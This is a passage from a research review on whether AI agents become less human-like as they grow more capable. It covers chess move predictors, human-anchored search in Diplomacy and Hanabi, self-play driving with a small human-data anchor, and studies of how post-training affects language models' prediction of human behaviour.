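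The anchors and the value estimates also came from human games. The 1900 network started hundreds of points below the players it copied, so much of the range in which it improved on both measures is probably at or below their level. The results provide little evidence about programs far above human level.

Jacob and colleagues found similar patterns in Diplomacy, a strategy game, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. In Hanabi they used the exponential formula directly, with an anchor trained on about 236,000 two-player games. Search predicted human moves as well as the anchor did or slightly better, and it greatly raised the program's score when it played with copies of itself. Playing with a copy is easier than playing with a person, so the higher score shows better play but not necessarily better cooperation with people.

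### Maia-3 and better prediction without search

The 2022 accuracy figures for chess are out of date. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues published in May 2026, predicts 57.1% of moves on Allie's test set without search. The best earlier system, Allie with search, predicts 55.9%. Maia-3 has 79 million parameters, compared with Allie's 355 million. A Maia-3 version with 5 million parameters still reaches 55.4%.

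The gain comes from a design called Chessformer, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input. At every layer, the network calculates how much each square should draw on every other. In most networks of this type, that calculation depends partly on a fixed measure of distance, such as how many places apart two words are. Distance on a chessboard depends on the piece, since opposite corners are close for a bishop on the long diagonal but far apart for a king. Chessformer therefore computes the relationships between squares from each board position. When Monroe and colleagues replaced this method with a fixed scheme in a small model, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.7%.

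The improvement over earlier models grows with the players' ratings and reaches about five percentage points for very strong play. For weak players, accuracy appears to level off near 50%. Monroe and colleagues explain the difference this way: weak players are too inconsistent for even a perfect model to predict well, and the patterns in their play are simple enough that small models already capture most of them. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires more chess knowledge.

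This explanation gives the fourth view some support that does not depend on search. Predicting a strong player requires recognising good moves, so a network that gets better at recognising them can become a better predictor without any change in its objective. The explanation also suggests that the benefit of search seen in the 2022 results should shrink as anchors improve, because search improves prediction where the anchor has missed something about good play. Allie's search already added only 0.2 points. Carlson's Matilda shows that prediction can still be improved above a rating of 2800, though it does this with an engine's calculations.

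Much of the progress in predicting human moves has nothing to do with strength. Giving the small Chessformer model the seven previous positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly for weak players. An ideal player would hardly need this history, because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position, but earlier moves reveal a person's plans and habits. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) added the last 20 moves to a small model trained on rapid games and gained 5.2 points over a version that saw only the board. Adding the clock gained another 2.4, for a total of 55.2%. (The test games differ from Allie's, so this figure does not rank Otter against Maia-3.) Improvements like these make a program more human-like at every level of skill, including levels where people play badly.

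### One design, two policies

Monroe and colleagues also used Chessformer to make Leela stronger. In matches of 2,000 games, Leela was 105 to 112 Elo points stronger with a Chessformer network than with an older network of about the same size. The component that improved human prediction also added 83 Elo points to a small model without search. They conclude that human compatibility and task performance "need not be opposing goals".

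This view is well supported as a claim about design. A network suited to the geometry of chess learns more from any set of chess games, whether people or engines played them. But the paper does not show that one program can be both the strongest and the most human-like. Maia-3, trained on human games, and Leela-CF, trained on Leela's games, are separate networks that choose different moves.

Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, tested BT4, a Leela network with a Chessformer design that its developers trained for strength, on human blitz games. It matched 41.3% of the moves, while Allie without search matched 56.4%. (They measured Allie slightly higher than Monroe and colleagues did, so the two papers' figures are not exactly comparable.) The Chessformer design set the record for predicting human moves, but this version, trained to win, scored 15 percentage points below Allie, an older predictor.

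BT4 predicts stronger players' moves better. It matched 39.2% of moves in a sample of Lichess games and 47.7% in a sample of recent over-the-board tournament games. The original Maia networks' match rate barely changed, from 48.0% to 48.6%. Tournament players may follow well-known openings for longer, which would help an engine match them, but BT4's increase also fits the idea that people play more like a strong program as they improve.

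Siu and Istead then froze all of BT4's weights and attached a second, trainable branch that receives a written description of the game, such as the players' ratings and the opening. The branch adjusts the signals passing through the frozen layers and makes a final correction to the move probabilities. After training on human games, the combined system, UniMaia, matched 55.5% of the moves in the same blitz test. It learned from about 67 million positions, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2, which scored 52.3% on that test. BT4, which was trained to win, had evidently learned most of what is needed to predict human moves, even though its own choices match them poorly.

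UniMaia still contains two policies, because BT4 plays its usual strong moves without the branch and different moves with it. Siu and Istead tested the system only on recorded games, so its playing strength with the branch attached is unknown.

No single policy can be both the best predictor of a group of players and stronger than they are. A policy that predicted them perfectly would choose each move as often as they do, so its moves would on average be exactly as good as theirs. Lowering the temperature can add some strength without changing the most probable move, so move-matching accuracy stays the same, but the policy then fits the full range of moves that people play less closely. The fourth view is therefore right about the imitators in this report that play below the level of the people they copy, since these can improve on both measures. A program that already plays at that level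 can only limit how much human-likeness it loses with each further gain in strength.

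## When the other players are human

A good chess move works even if nobody expected it, but when a program has to work with people, a good move can fail because the others expected a different one. Acting like a human may then be part of the skill.

### Safe strategies and shared conventions

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, v. One player has a strategy, which may include random choices, that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that holds the first player to at most v on average. In a balanced game v is zero, so a player with the right strategy can't lose on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, credit this fact for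 the success of self-play in chess, Go and poker. Sound self-play methods approach such a strategy, which is safe against people even if the program has never played against one.

A program doesn't need to know about people to avoid losing a zero-sum game on average, but that knowledge can help it win more. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone, including a person who always plays rock. A player who knew of that habit would win every round by playing paper.

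The guarantee no longer holds in cooperative games. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each driver steers to their own left or right. Both score 1 if they make the same choice and pass, and 0 if they don't. Suppose also that people in this district steer right 90% of the time.

| Program | Average score with its own copy | Average score with a local driver |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, settled on left | 1.00 | 0.10 |
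| Self-play, settled on right | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Imitator that samples its moves | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Self-play from a random start is equally likely to settle on either side, because both conventions work perfectly among copies of the same program. A designer who tested the left-hand program only against itself would see nothing wrong. The imitator avoids that failure but also copies people's occasional wrong turns. No program can average more than 0.90 with these drivers, and the only information needed to reach that score is which side they prefer.

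Bakhtin and colleagues regard language as the clearest example of such a convention. Agents that learned to communicate only with copies of themselves would almost certainly not speak English.

The board game Diplomacy shows the difference within a single game. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, writing their orders in secret and revealing them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and a player rarely gets far without such help, although only one can win outright by controlling 18 centres. In the "no-press" version the players may not talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. Researchers usually score an unfinished game by dividing one point among the players in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. The scores always add up to one, so the game is zero-sum, but von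 Neumann's guarantee covers only two players. DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the same method produced an agent for the seven-player game that played poorly with anyone but copies of itself.

### Search when everyone moves at once

The tree search used in chess assumes that players take turns and see each other's moves. In Diplomacy, the best orders depend on what the others are ordering at the same moment, which depends on what they expect in turn. Programs handle this by simulating the same turn many times and letting every simulated player adjust. One standard method, called Hedge, works as follows:

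1. Each player starts with a regret of zero for every candidate action.
2. Each player draws an action from a policy in which the probability of action a is proportional to exp(R(a)), where R(a) is its regret.
3. Each player compares what every action would have earned against the others' drawn actions with what their own policy earned on average, and adds the difference to that action's regret.
4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the program plays the average of its policies over all rounds.

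In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies approach the safe strategies. In other games, the joint play approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which no player would have done better by committing in advance to one fixed action. Nothing in the procedure makes it more likely to reach an equilibrium that people use.

Jacob and colleagues added an anchor to Hedge and called the result piKL-Hedge. Each simulated player now maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence of its policy from an imitation policy τ, which is the penalty described in the previous section. In round t, the policy is

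π_t(a) ∝ exp{ [Q(a) + λ log τ(a)] / [1/(ηt) + λ] },

where Q(a) is the average reward that action a would have earned against the others' actions so far, and η is a learning rate. In early rounds the term 1/(ηt) keeps the policy from reacting too strongly to a few samples. As that term fades, the formula becomes τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), the same solution as for a single decision-maker. The difference is that Q(a) shifts from round to round as the other players adapt.

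On the narrow road, with the local drivers as the anchor and λ at 0.5, two piKL-Hedge players both end up steering right 98% of the time. The anchor determines which convention they follow, and the search removes most of the wrong turns. If the anchor is weakened by setting λ below about 0.18, a second stable outcome appears in which both players almost always steer left, because a player who expects the other to go left gains more by matching than the penalty takes away. The search starts with the local drivers' preference for the right, so it would normally still settle there, but the penalty alone no longer rules out the wrong convention.

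Jacob and colleagues proved two guarantees. One covers games with any number of players and limits how far the average policy can move from the anchor:

KL(average policy, τ) ≤ (R_T/T + D) / λ.

Here D is the range of possible rewards and R_T is the player's total regret after T rounds, measured with the penalty included. Regret grows only as fast as log T, so the limit approaches D/λ. The other guarantee is that, in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies approach a pair from which neither player could gain more than λβ by switching strategy. Here β is the largest value of log(1/τ(a)) among the candidate actions.

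No value of λ makes both guarantees informative. The KL divergence of any policy from the anchor can't exceed β, so the limit D/λ is informative only when it is smaller than β, which means that λβ is larger than D. But then the other guarantee allows a player to gain more than the whole range of rewards, so it restricts nothing. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the rarest action has an anchor probability of 1%, β is 4.6. At λ = 0.1, the gain is at most 0.46, but the limit on the distance is 10, which is above β. At λ = 0.5, the distance is at most 2, but the limit on the gain is 2.3, which is above the range of rewards. The proofs show that λ has an effect in the intended direction, but only experiments can show how well a given value works.

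### Anchored search in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues' agent takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from an imitation policy, simulates the turn 512 times, and evaluates the resulting positions with a value network trained on human games. They tested one copy of the agent against six copies of the imitation policy, and also in games with seven players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs. An equal share of the points is 14.3%. The last column gives the score in the same pool for regret matching, a similar search with no anchor.

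| λ | Score against six imitators | Score in the mixed pool | Regret matching in that pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 (Hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted the orders in 226 human games as accurately as the imitation policy did, and Jacob and colleagues report that it scored 1.4 times as much. Compared with an equal share instead, its score would be nearly 1.5 times as high. At λ = 0.001, the agent scored higher than the searches without an anchor and predicted about 6% more of the human orders. The imitation policy scored only 7.9% in that pool.

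The most important result is that the Diplomacy agent was strongest at λ = 0.001, a mild penalty, and weaker with no penalty. In the chess and Go tests, the weakest penalty always produced the strongest play, so every step towards human moves made play weaker. An agent that searches without an anchor assumes that the other players will follow its own equilibrium. A lightly anchored agent predicts something closer to what human-like players do, so it responds to them better.

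The evidence has weaknesses, though. The six imitators followed the agent's anchor policy at a lower temperature, so the agent had a nearly perfect model of them, which it would not have of people. In the mixed pool, where the other players varied more, the lead of 1.6 points could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of 0.7. A little human-likeness seems to help in this game, but the agent that predicted people best, at λ = 0.1, scored less than half as much as regret matching.

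Anchored search improved on the imitation policy's predictions in chess and Go, but not in Diplomacy. Self-play agents predicted people much worse. DORA's most likely order matched the human order 29.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for HumanDNVI-NPU, which began its self-play from human games.

### A tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues combined anchored search with self-play to build an agent called Diplodocus. It improves on piKL-Hedge by giving the simulated players different values of λ. In each round of the search, every player gets a random value between 0.0001 and 0.1, so the search accounts for some players who stay close to human habits and others who mainly pursue points. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, which lets it depart further from human habits than it generally assumes the others will. On the opening turn it uses 0.01 instead, which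 makes its play more varied and closer to human openings.

It is trained like DORA, except that it uses anchored search instead of ordinary search, and the anchor stays fixed throughout. The researchers could therefore compare several ways of using human data. They had each agent play games with a varied set of other programs, where an equal share is again 14.3%.

| Agent | How it uses human data | Score |
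|---|---|---|
| DORA | Not at all | 13% |
| DNVI | Starts self-play from an imitation policy | 15% |
| BRBot | Learns the best reply to an imitation policy | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starts from human data and keeps its self-play close to human proposals | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored throughout, with a stronger anchor in training | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored throughout, with a weaker anchor in training | 29% |

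Starting from human play added little for DNVI, which drifted away from human moves during training, as DORA did. Diplodocus-High, by contrast, became stronger during training and still predicted people well. DNVI's drift suggests that AlphaGo Master's moves may not have stayed human either, even though it started from human games.

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

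| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The 14-point difference between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence that pure self-play does badly when the other players are people. DORA's score was close to an equal share, but far below what similar training achieved with an anchor. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from starting with human data and how much from the anchor, because DORA had neither and DNVI didn't play in the tournament.

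BRBot's result is harder to interpret. It learned to exploit a model of people, with no penalty for playing unlike them, and its score is statistically indistinguishable from those of the two Diplodocus agents. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that such an agent learns to rely on blunders that the imitation policy makes but people rarely do. The results of games among programs support this argument, but 50 games against people are too few to confirm it. They also acknowledge that their contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

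Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which of the two Diplodocus agents was stronger.

Meta's agent Cicero, also published in 2022, took this approach to the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate. Its planner chose moves using search anchored to human play, and a language model trained on human messages wrote messages to go with them. In an online league, Cicero scored well above the average of the human players it faced. Self-play alone could hardly have produced such an agent, since the other players had to understand its messages.

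### Cooperation in Hanabi and Overcooked

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry, while Hanabi is purely cooperative. Players see everyone's cards but their own, and must play each colour's cards in order from 1 to 5. A team can score up to 25 points, but three invalid plays end the game with a score of zero. Hints are limited, and each may name only a colour or a number. Experienced players therefore give hints extra meanings, such as "play this card now", which work only if both players know them.

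Jacob and colleagues added a penalty to a search method called SPARTA, which estimates the value of each move by assuming that everyone will follow the imitation policy afterwards. The table shows how well the method predicted people and how it scored when both partners used it and drew their moves at random from their probabilities. (Hanabi rewards are on a larger scale, so these values of λ are not comparable with those for Diplomacy.)

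| Policy | Human moves predicted | Average score with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| Search, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Search, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search, no penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |

The imitation policy falls unusually far short of the people it learned from. They averaged 15.9 points, and it averages 8.8 when paired with a copy of itself, probably because a few unlucky samples from its move probabilities are enough to lose the whole game. When it always plays its most probable move, its score rises to 19.7.

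Search with a modest penalty for departing from the imitation policy beats search without one, probably for a reason specific to cooperation. Each searching player assumes that their partner follows the imitation policy. If both search without a penalty, both depart from that policy and both assumptions are wrong. The penalty keeps them close enough to it for their plans to fit together. When only one partner searches, the assumption is correct, and the penalty adds only 0.6 points, compared with 2.9 when both search.

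These scores come from programs playing with programs. An imitation policy helps the copies coordinate because both have access to it, and another shared policy might work as well. The human policy is useful because people already know it. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Hanabi agents trained by self-play without human data did poorly with people or human-like partners.

The video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and must deliver soups quickly, provides a more direct test. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained some agents by self-play and others with a partner made by behaviour cloning from human games. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but the agents trained with a human model generally did better with real people. Like BRBot, these agents learned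 whatever worked best alongside a simulated person rather than imitating one, so the human data shaped what they expected of their partner and only indirectly how they moved. The same distinction between modelling a partner and imitating one underlies the chess partners designed for weaker players, described earlier.

### Driving with half an hour of human data

Driving resembles the narrow-road example, but has far more conventions and much higher stakes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human driving data a self-play program needs in order to fit in with people. Their simulated cars get +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The scoring has no rules about lanes, speed or giving way.

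The researchers first cloned an anchor policy from 200 nine-second recordings, 30 minutes in all, of experts driving cars owned by the self-driving company Waymo. They then trained a new policy from scratch in simulated traffic where every other road user was a copy of the same new policy. Training covered 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Throughout, they penalized the new policy's KL divergence from the anchor, measured in the same direction as in the tree-search penalty.

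In the main test, each policy drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while every other road user followed a recorded path. SMART, the imitation model in the comparison, had extra training to correct the drift that affects imitators.

| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
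| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

A collision counts as the car's fault if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of a model that had learned from 52 days of driving. But the car also left the road more than twice as often as without an anchor. The combined rate of all collisions and road departures therefore hardly changed, at about 3.3% without the anchor and 3.4% with it. The 30-hour anchor reduced the combined rate to about 2.5%, so more human data did help, though the at-fault rate doesn't show it.

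Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the anchor made collisions less severe. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the figures for the car without an anchor can't all be right. The reported average speed change is 2.1 metres per second, but the shares above 5 and 15 miles per hour imply an average of at least 2.4.

The anchored car was more human-like on every measure used. It scored 0.725 for realism on a benchmark that compares simulated driving with recordings, against 0.680 for self-play alone. Its average distance from where the human driver had been at the same moment fell from 14.1 metres to 5.9. SMART scored highest for realism, at 0.755, but collided more often than either self-play policy, so the best imitator of people was not the best at the task, as in chess.

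Most of the improvement in human-likeness came from driving at a more human speed. Without an anchor, the car's position was off by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres to the side. It usually followed roughly the right path but drove too fast, finishing its trips in 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the anchored car. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that this kind of training discounts later rewards, so it favours early arrival. The anchor therefore partly corrected a flaw in the reward, which a penalty for haste might also have fixed. Some of the improvement does seem to have come from following conventions, since the researchers saw the anchored car keep longer distances, cut in less and yield at junctions.

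The anchor itself drove poorly, reaching its destination without an incident in only 37% of scenes in the same kind of test. The anchored car learned to drive competently through self-play, and the anchor was needed only to guide it towards kinds of competent driving that people would recognise. Real recordings also contributed more than the 30 minutes, because they supplied the road maps, starting positions and destinations for up to 50,000 training scenes. When trained on only ten such scenes, the anchored car had an at-fault collision rate of 14%.

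The most serious limit is that the other road users were recordings. They don't brake, swerve or wait for the car being tested, and some drive straight into it. A car that succeeds among them can fit around what people did on one occasion, but coordination also requires each driver to respond to the other. Cornelisse and colleagues showed that this test can easily mislead. Policies trained directly against recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than any other in the table, but did worse when they drove among copies of themselves.

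The researchers also tested the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, where collisions are likelier. Among recorded drivers, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%, but SMART with 52 days of data did about as well, at 2.7%. When the other cars followed a simple rule that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, the anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the share of trips completed without incident stayed at 89%. Those cars react by a formula, so the test can't show whether people would find the anchored car easier to drive alongside.

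### A trial that varies only the anchor

Measuring how much human-likeness helps an AI work with people would require live trials that vary only the strength of the anchor. Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low come closest to this. Training for both simulated one player type that stayed close to human play (λ = 0.1) and one freer type, with λ = 0.01 for High and 0.0001 for Low. Both used the same settings in the tournament. Their scores of 27% and 26% show no effect, but the test was far too small to detect a modest one. A standard error of four points over 50 games implies a standard deviation of about 28 points per game. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would require roughly 500 games per setting, each occupying six people for several hours.

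An experiment with Hanabi would take fewer resources. With search and no random draws, the scores of Jacob and colleagues' agents vary by only about 2.5 points between games, so about 100 games per setting could reveal a one-point difference. Scores would probably vary more in games with people, but each game needs only one person.

Such a trial should vary two anchors separately, as the design of Diplodocus already allows. One sets how human the program expects the others to be, and the other sets how human its own actions are. If results with people depended mainly on the first, a program could do well with them while acting in ways they would not, provided it predicted them well. If results also worsened when the program's own actions became less human, its partners must be relying on their expectations of it. For driving, the same trial could have people drive in a shared simulator with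 anchored and unanchored cars, matched for speed so that differences in speed aren't mistaken for differences in convention.

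## Whether more capable language models resemble people less

A language model starts out as an imitator. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote, using the same cross-entropy loss as the chess imitators. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, give answers that people approve of and solve problems correctly. Many developers of open models release both versions, so researchers can measure how well a model predicts people before and after it becomes more useful.

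Pretraining and post-training can both make a model more capable, but they seem to affect human-likeness differently. Larger and newer base models generally predict people better, while post-training often makes models predict people worse, with important exceptions.

### Before and after post-training

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. A model reads the instructions and everything in the session so far, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the participant's next response. The score is the negative log-likelihood, as in chess.

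In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average gap, in standard deviations, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images, all below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people often reason by rules of thumb, which base models learn from human text and then lose when they are trained to give correct answers.

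Across four generations of Qwen models, the base models became better at predicting people, and the gap between the base and instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16. The gap can widen just because the base models improve faster, so its growth doesn't show that newer instruction-tuned models predict people worse than older ones.

Post-trained models also tend to concentrate their probability on one answer, as a low temperature does. But lowering the temperature doesn't change accuracy, and the post-trained models' accuracy fell, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

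Further training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, a Llama model further trained on part of the Psych-201 data, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did in experiments it had not seen, with an effect size of 0.28. As in the fourth view, much depends on what the training rewards.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. But the post-trained models usually predicted better when people made only a single decision.

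| Decisions | Comparisons won by the base model | Won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

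The first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion could be chance, but the reversal in later rounds is clear. Shapira and colleagues attribute it to the difference between how people should act and how they do act. In a single simple decision, people stay fairly close to textbook behaviour. Once they have a history with an opponent, they retaliate, bluff and reward past favours. If post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people, the models would have done worse everywhere. One reservation is that the participants played against language models, though they did not know this for certain.

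The paper describes post-training with the same formula as anchored search, except that the base model is the anchor and people's approval of an answer replaces a move's value. The turning-point rule therefore applies here too. Stronger training improves prediction as long as people's real answers would earn more approval than the model's. Beyond that point, it makes prediction worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model predicts people will cooperate 60% of the time, and that approval is 1 for cooperating and 0 for refusing. With a penalty λ of 1, post-training raises the prediction to 80%. If 80% of people do cooperate in the first round, post-training lowers the average loss from 0.59 to 0.50. If only 40% cooperate after a few betrayals and the two models' predictions have not changed, post-training raises the average loss from 0.75 to 1.06. Real post-training is more complicated,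 but the example shows how the same change can improve predictions in one round and worsen them in a later one.

People also approve of answers they would not have given themselves. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, found that training on preferences can make a model's responses less human-like even when people supplied both the preferences and the responses. The responses became less human-like as the weight on preferences increased in either direction. The formula predicts this for a model that already matches people closely, because any reweighting moves it away from them.

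### Knowing what people do and deciding as they do

A large benchmark called SimBench seems to point the other way. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys and experiments. The models had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. The score for a question is, in essence,

100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people),

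where the distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, and treating all the answers as equally likely scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

SimBench scores also rose with general ability. Across eight models, they correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with competition mathematics. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics. The correlation with MMLU-Pro is therefore fairly secure, but eight models are too few to establish that the correlation with mathematics is weak.

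The two benchmarks give sharply different results for Qwen2.5-72B. Its base version was the best predictor in Psych-201, but on SimBench it scored 13.3, against 27.6 for the instruction-tuned version. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers obtained the models' predictions. Hu and colleagues used the probabilities that base models assigned to each answer, as in Psych-201, but asked instruction-tuned models to write down what percentage of the group would choose each answer, because this worked much better for those models than using their probabilities.

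An instruction-tuned model can thus describe a spread of human answers that its own probabilities do not reproduce. Knowing what people do is general knowledge, so it makes sense that it improves as models get more capable. But training for better answers can make models decide less like people. Maia-2 has a similar split when it represents a threat but plays the mistake a weak player would make. Because the two benchmarks differ in both task and method, we can't tell how much each difference contributes to their disagreement.

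In 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised SimBench scores by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed, and the benefit shrank steadily as they disagreed more. It disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question means a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more divided questions, the base models did better. Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, but lowered scores by 1.7 points by narrowing the models' answers.

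Sometimes nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and a model then has to predict that mistake confidently. SimBench's result concerns how much people agree, while the results on reasoning and repeated games concern how far people depart from what theory or good manners would recommend. A post-trained model is most likely to predict people well when most of them give the same answer and that answer is also the approved one. Even the best models did very badly on questions about manipulative attitudes and belief in conspiracies, often worse than a uniform guess.

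### What extra reasoning changes

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This usually helps with difficult problems, but it could make the models worse at predicting people who answered quickly or by habit. The available comparisons show little effect on average.

| Benchmark | Model | Score with little or no reasoning | Score with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
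| SimBench | GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| SimBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| SimBench | o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Security and privacy | GPT-5 | 60.02 | 59.07 |

The last row comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They turned 15 earlier studies of people into 30 tests, such as whether participants reveal more to a casual website than to a formal one. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. GPT-4.1 scored 50.4, while its smaller version, GPT-4.1-Mini, scored 61.0. Newer models did slightly better, with the GPT-5 versions averaging 59.9 and the GPT-4.1 versions 57.0.

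These figures are weak evidence that capability makes models less human-like. Li and colleagues ran no significance tests, and a one-point difference between GPT-5's two settings means little. The scoring of the 11 behaviour tests is also a problem because it gives simulations higher scores for larger effects, even if the effect in people was small. If people revealed something 1.4 times as often on the casual website, a simulation with the same ratio would score 54, while one with a ratio of 10 would score 75.

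Reasoning had a clearer effect in an experiment where the models made their own choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player chooses one of six potions and then guesses its recipe. People succeeded in 40% of rounds, though individuals varied widely. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often but did much worse in a surprise test on all the potions, which suggests that they had been repeating recipes they already knew.

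When Molinaro and colleagues prompted GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step, all three did better during learning, scoring above the human level, and repeated runs of each model became more alike. Fifty runs of one model with the same instructions would probably vary less than 175 different people in any case. But reasoning also reduced GPT-5's and Qwen's drop in the surprise test and brought GPT-5 close to people on potions it had never practised. The researchers conclude that reasoning changed their overall results little. Even Centaur, which learned from human experiments, matched people's choices of goals poorly.

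Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about strong models. They repeated three human experiments, which were a game about buying from a queue, a crowdfunding game and a survey about prices. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did not reproduce the main human result in any of them from the basic instructions alone, but did so in all three once the prompt explained how the experiment worked. The price survey shows why such an explanation can help. GPT-4o, an older model, turned down free products because it treated a price of zero as a mistake. When told that the researchers were varying the prices, it bought less as prices rose, as people do.

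This test is easier than predicting individuals, because it requires only that the main effect be statistically significant and in the right direction. In the queue game, GPT-4o passed only after the prompt also included instructions on how to reason, and its effects still differed in size from people's. One was −0.42, compared with −0.84 to −1.14 in three groups of people, and the other was 1.60, compared with 0.22 to 0.85. For the crowdfunding game, the added instructions were to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, which few people would work through explicitly. Passing with such a prompt is weak evidence that a model reasons as people do.

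A model can therefore reproduce an average effect while missing the differences between people. Describing the individual in the prompt does not easily fix this. Binz and colleagues added participants' age, nationality, education and other details, but the models' predictions of individual responses hardly changed. On SimBench, the five best models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when predicting the responses of a specific demographic group instead of the general population, though the researchers had chosen questions on which groups differed most.

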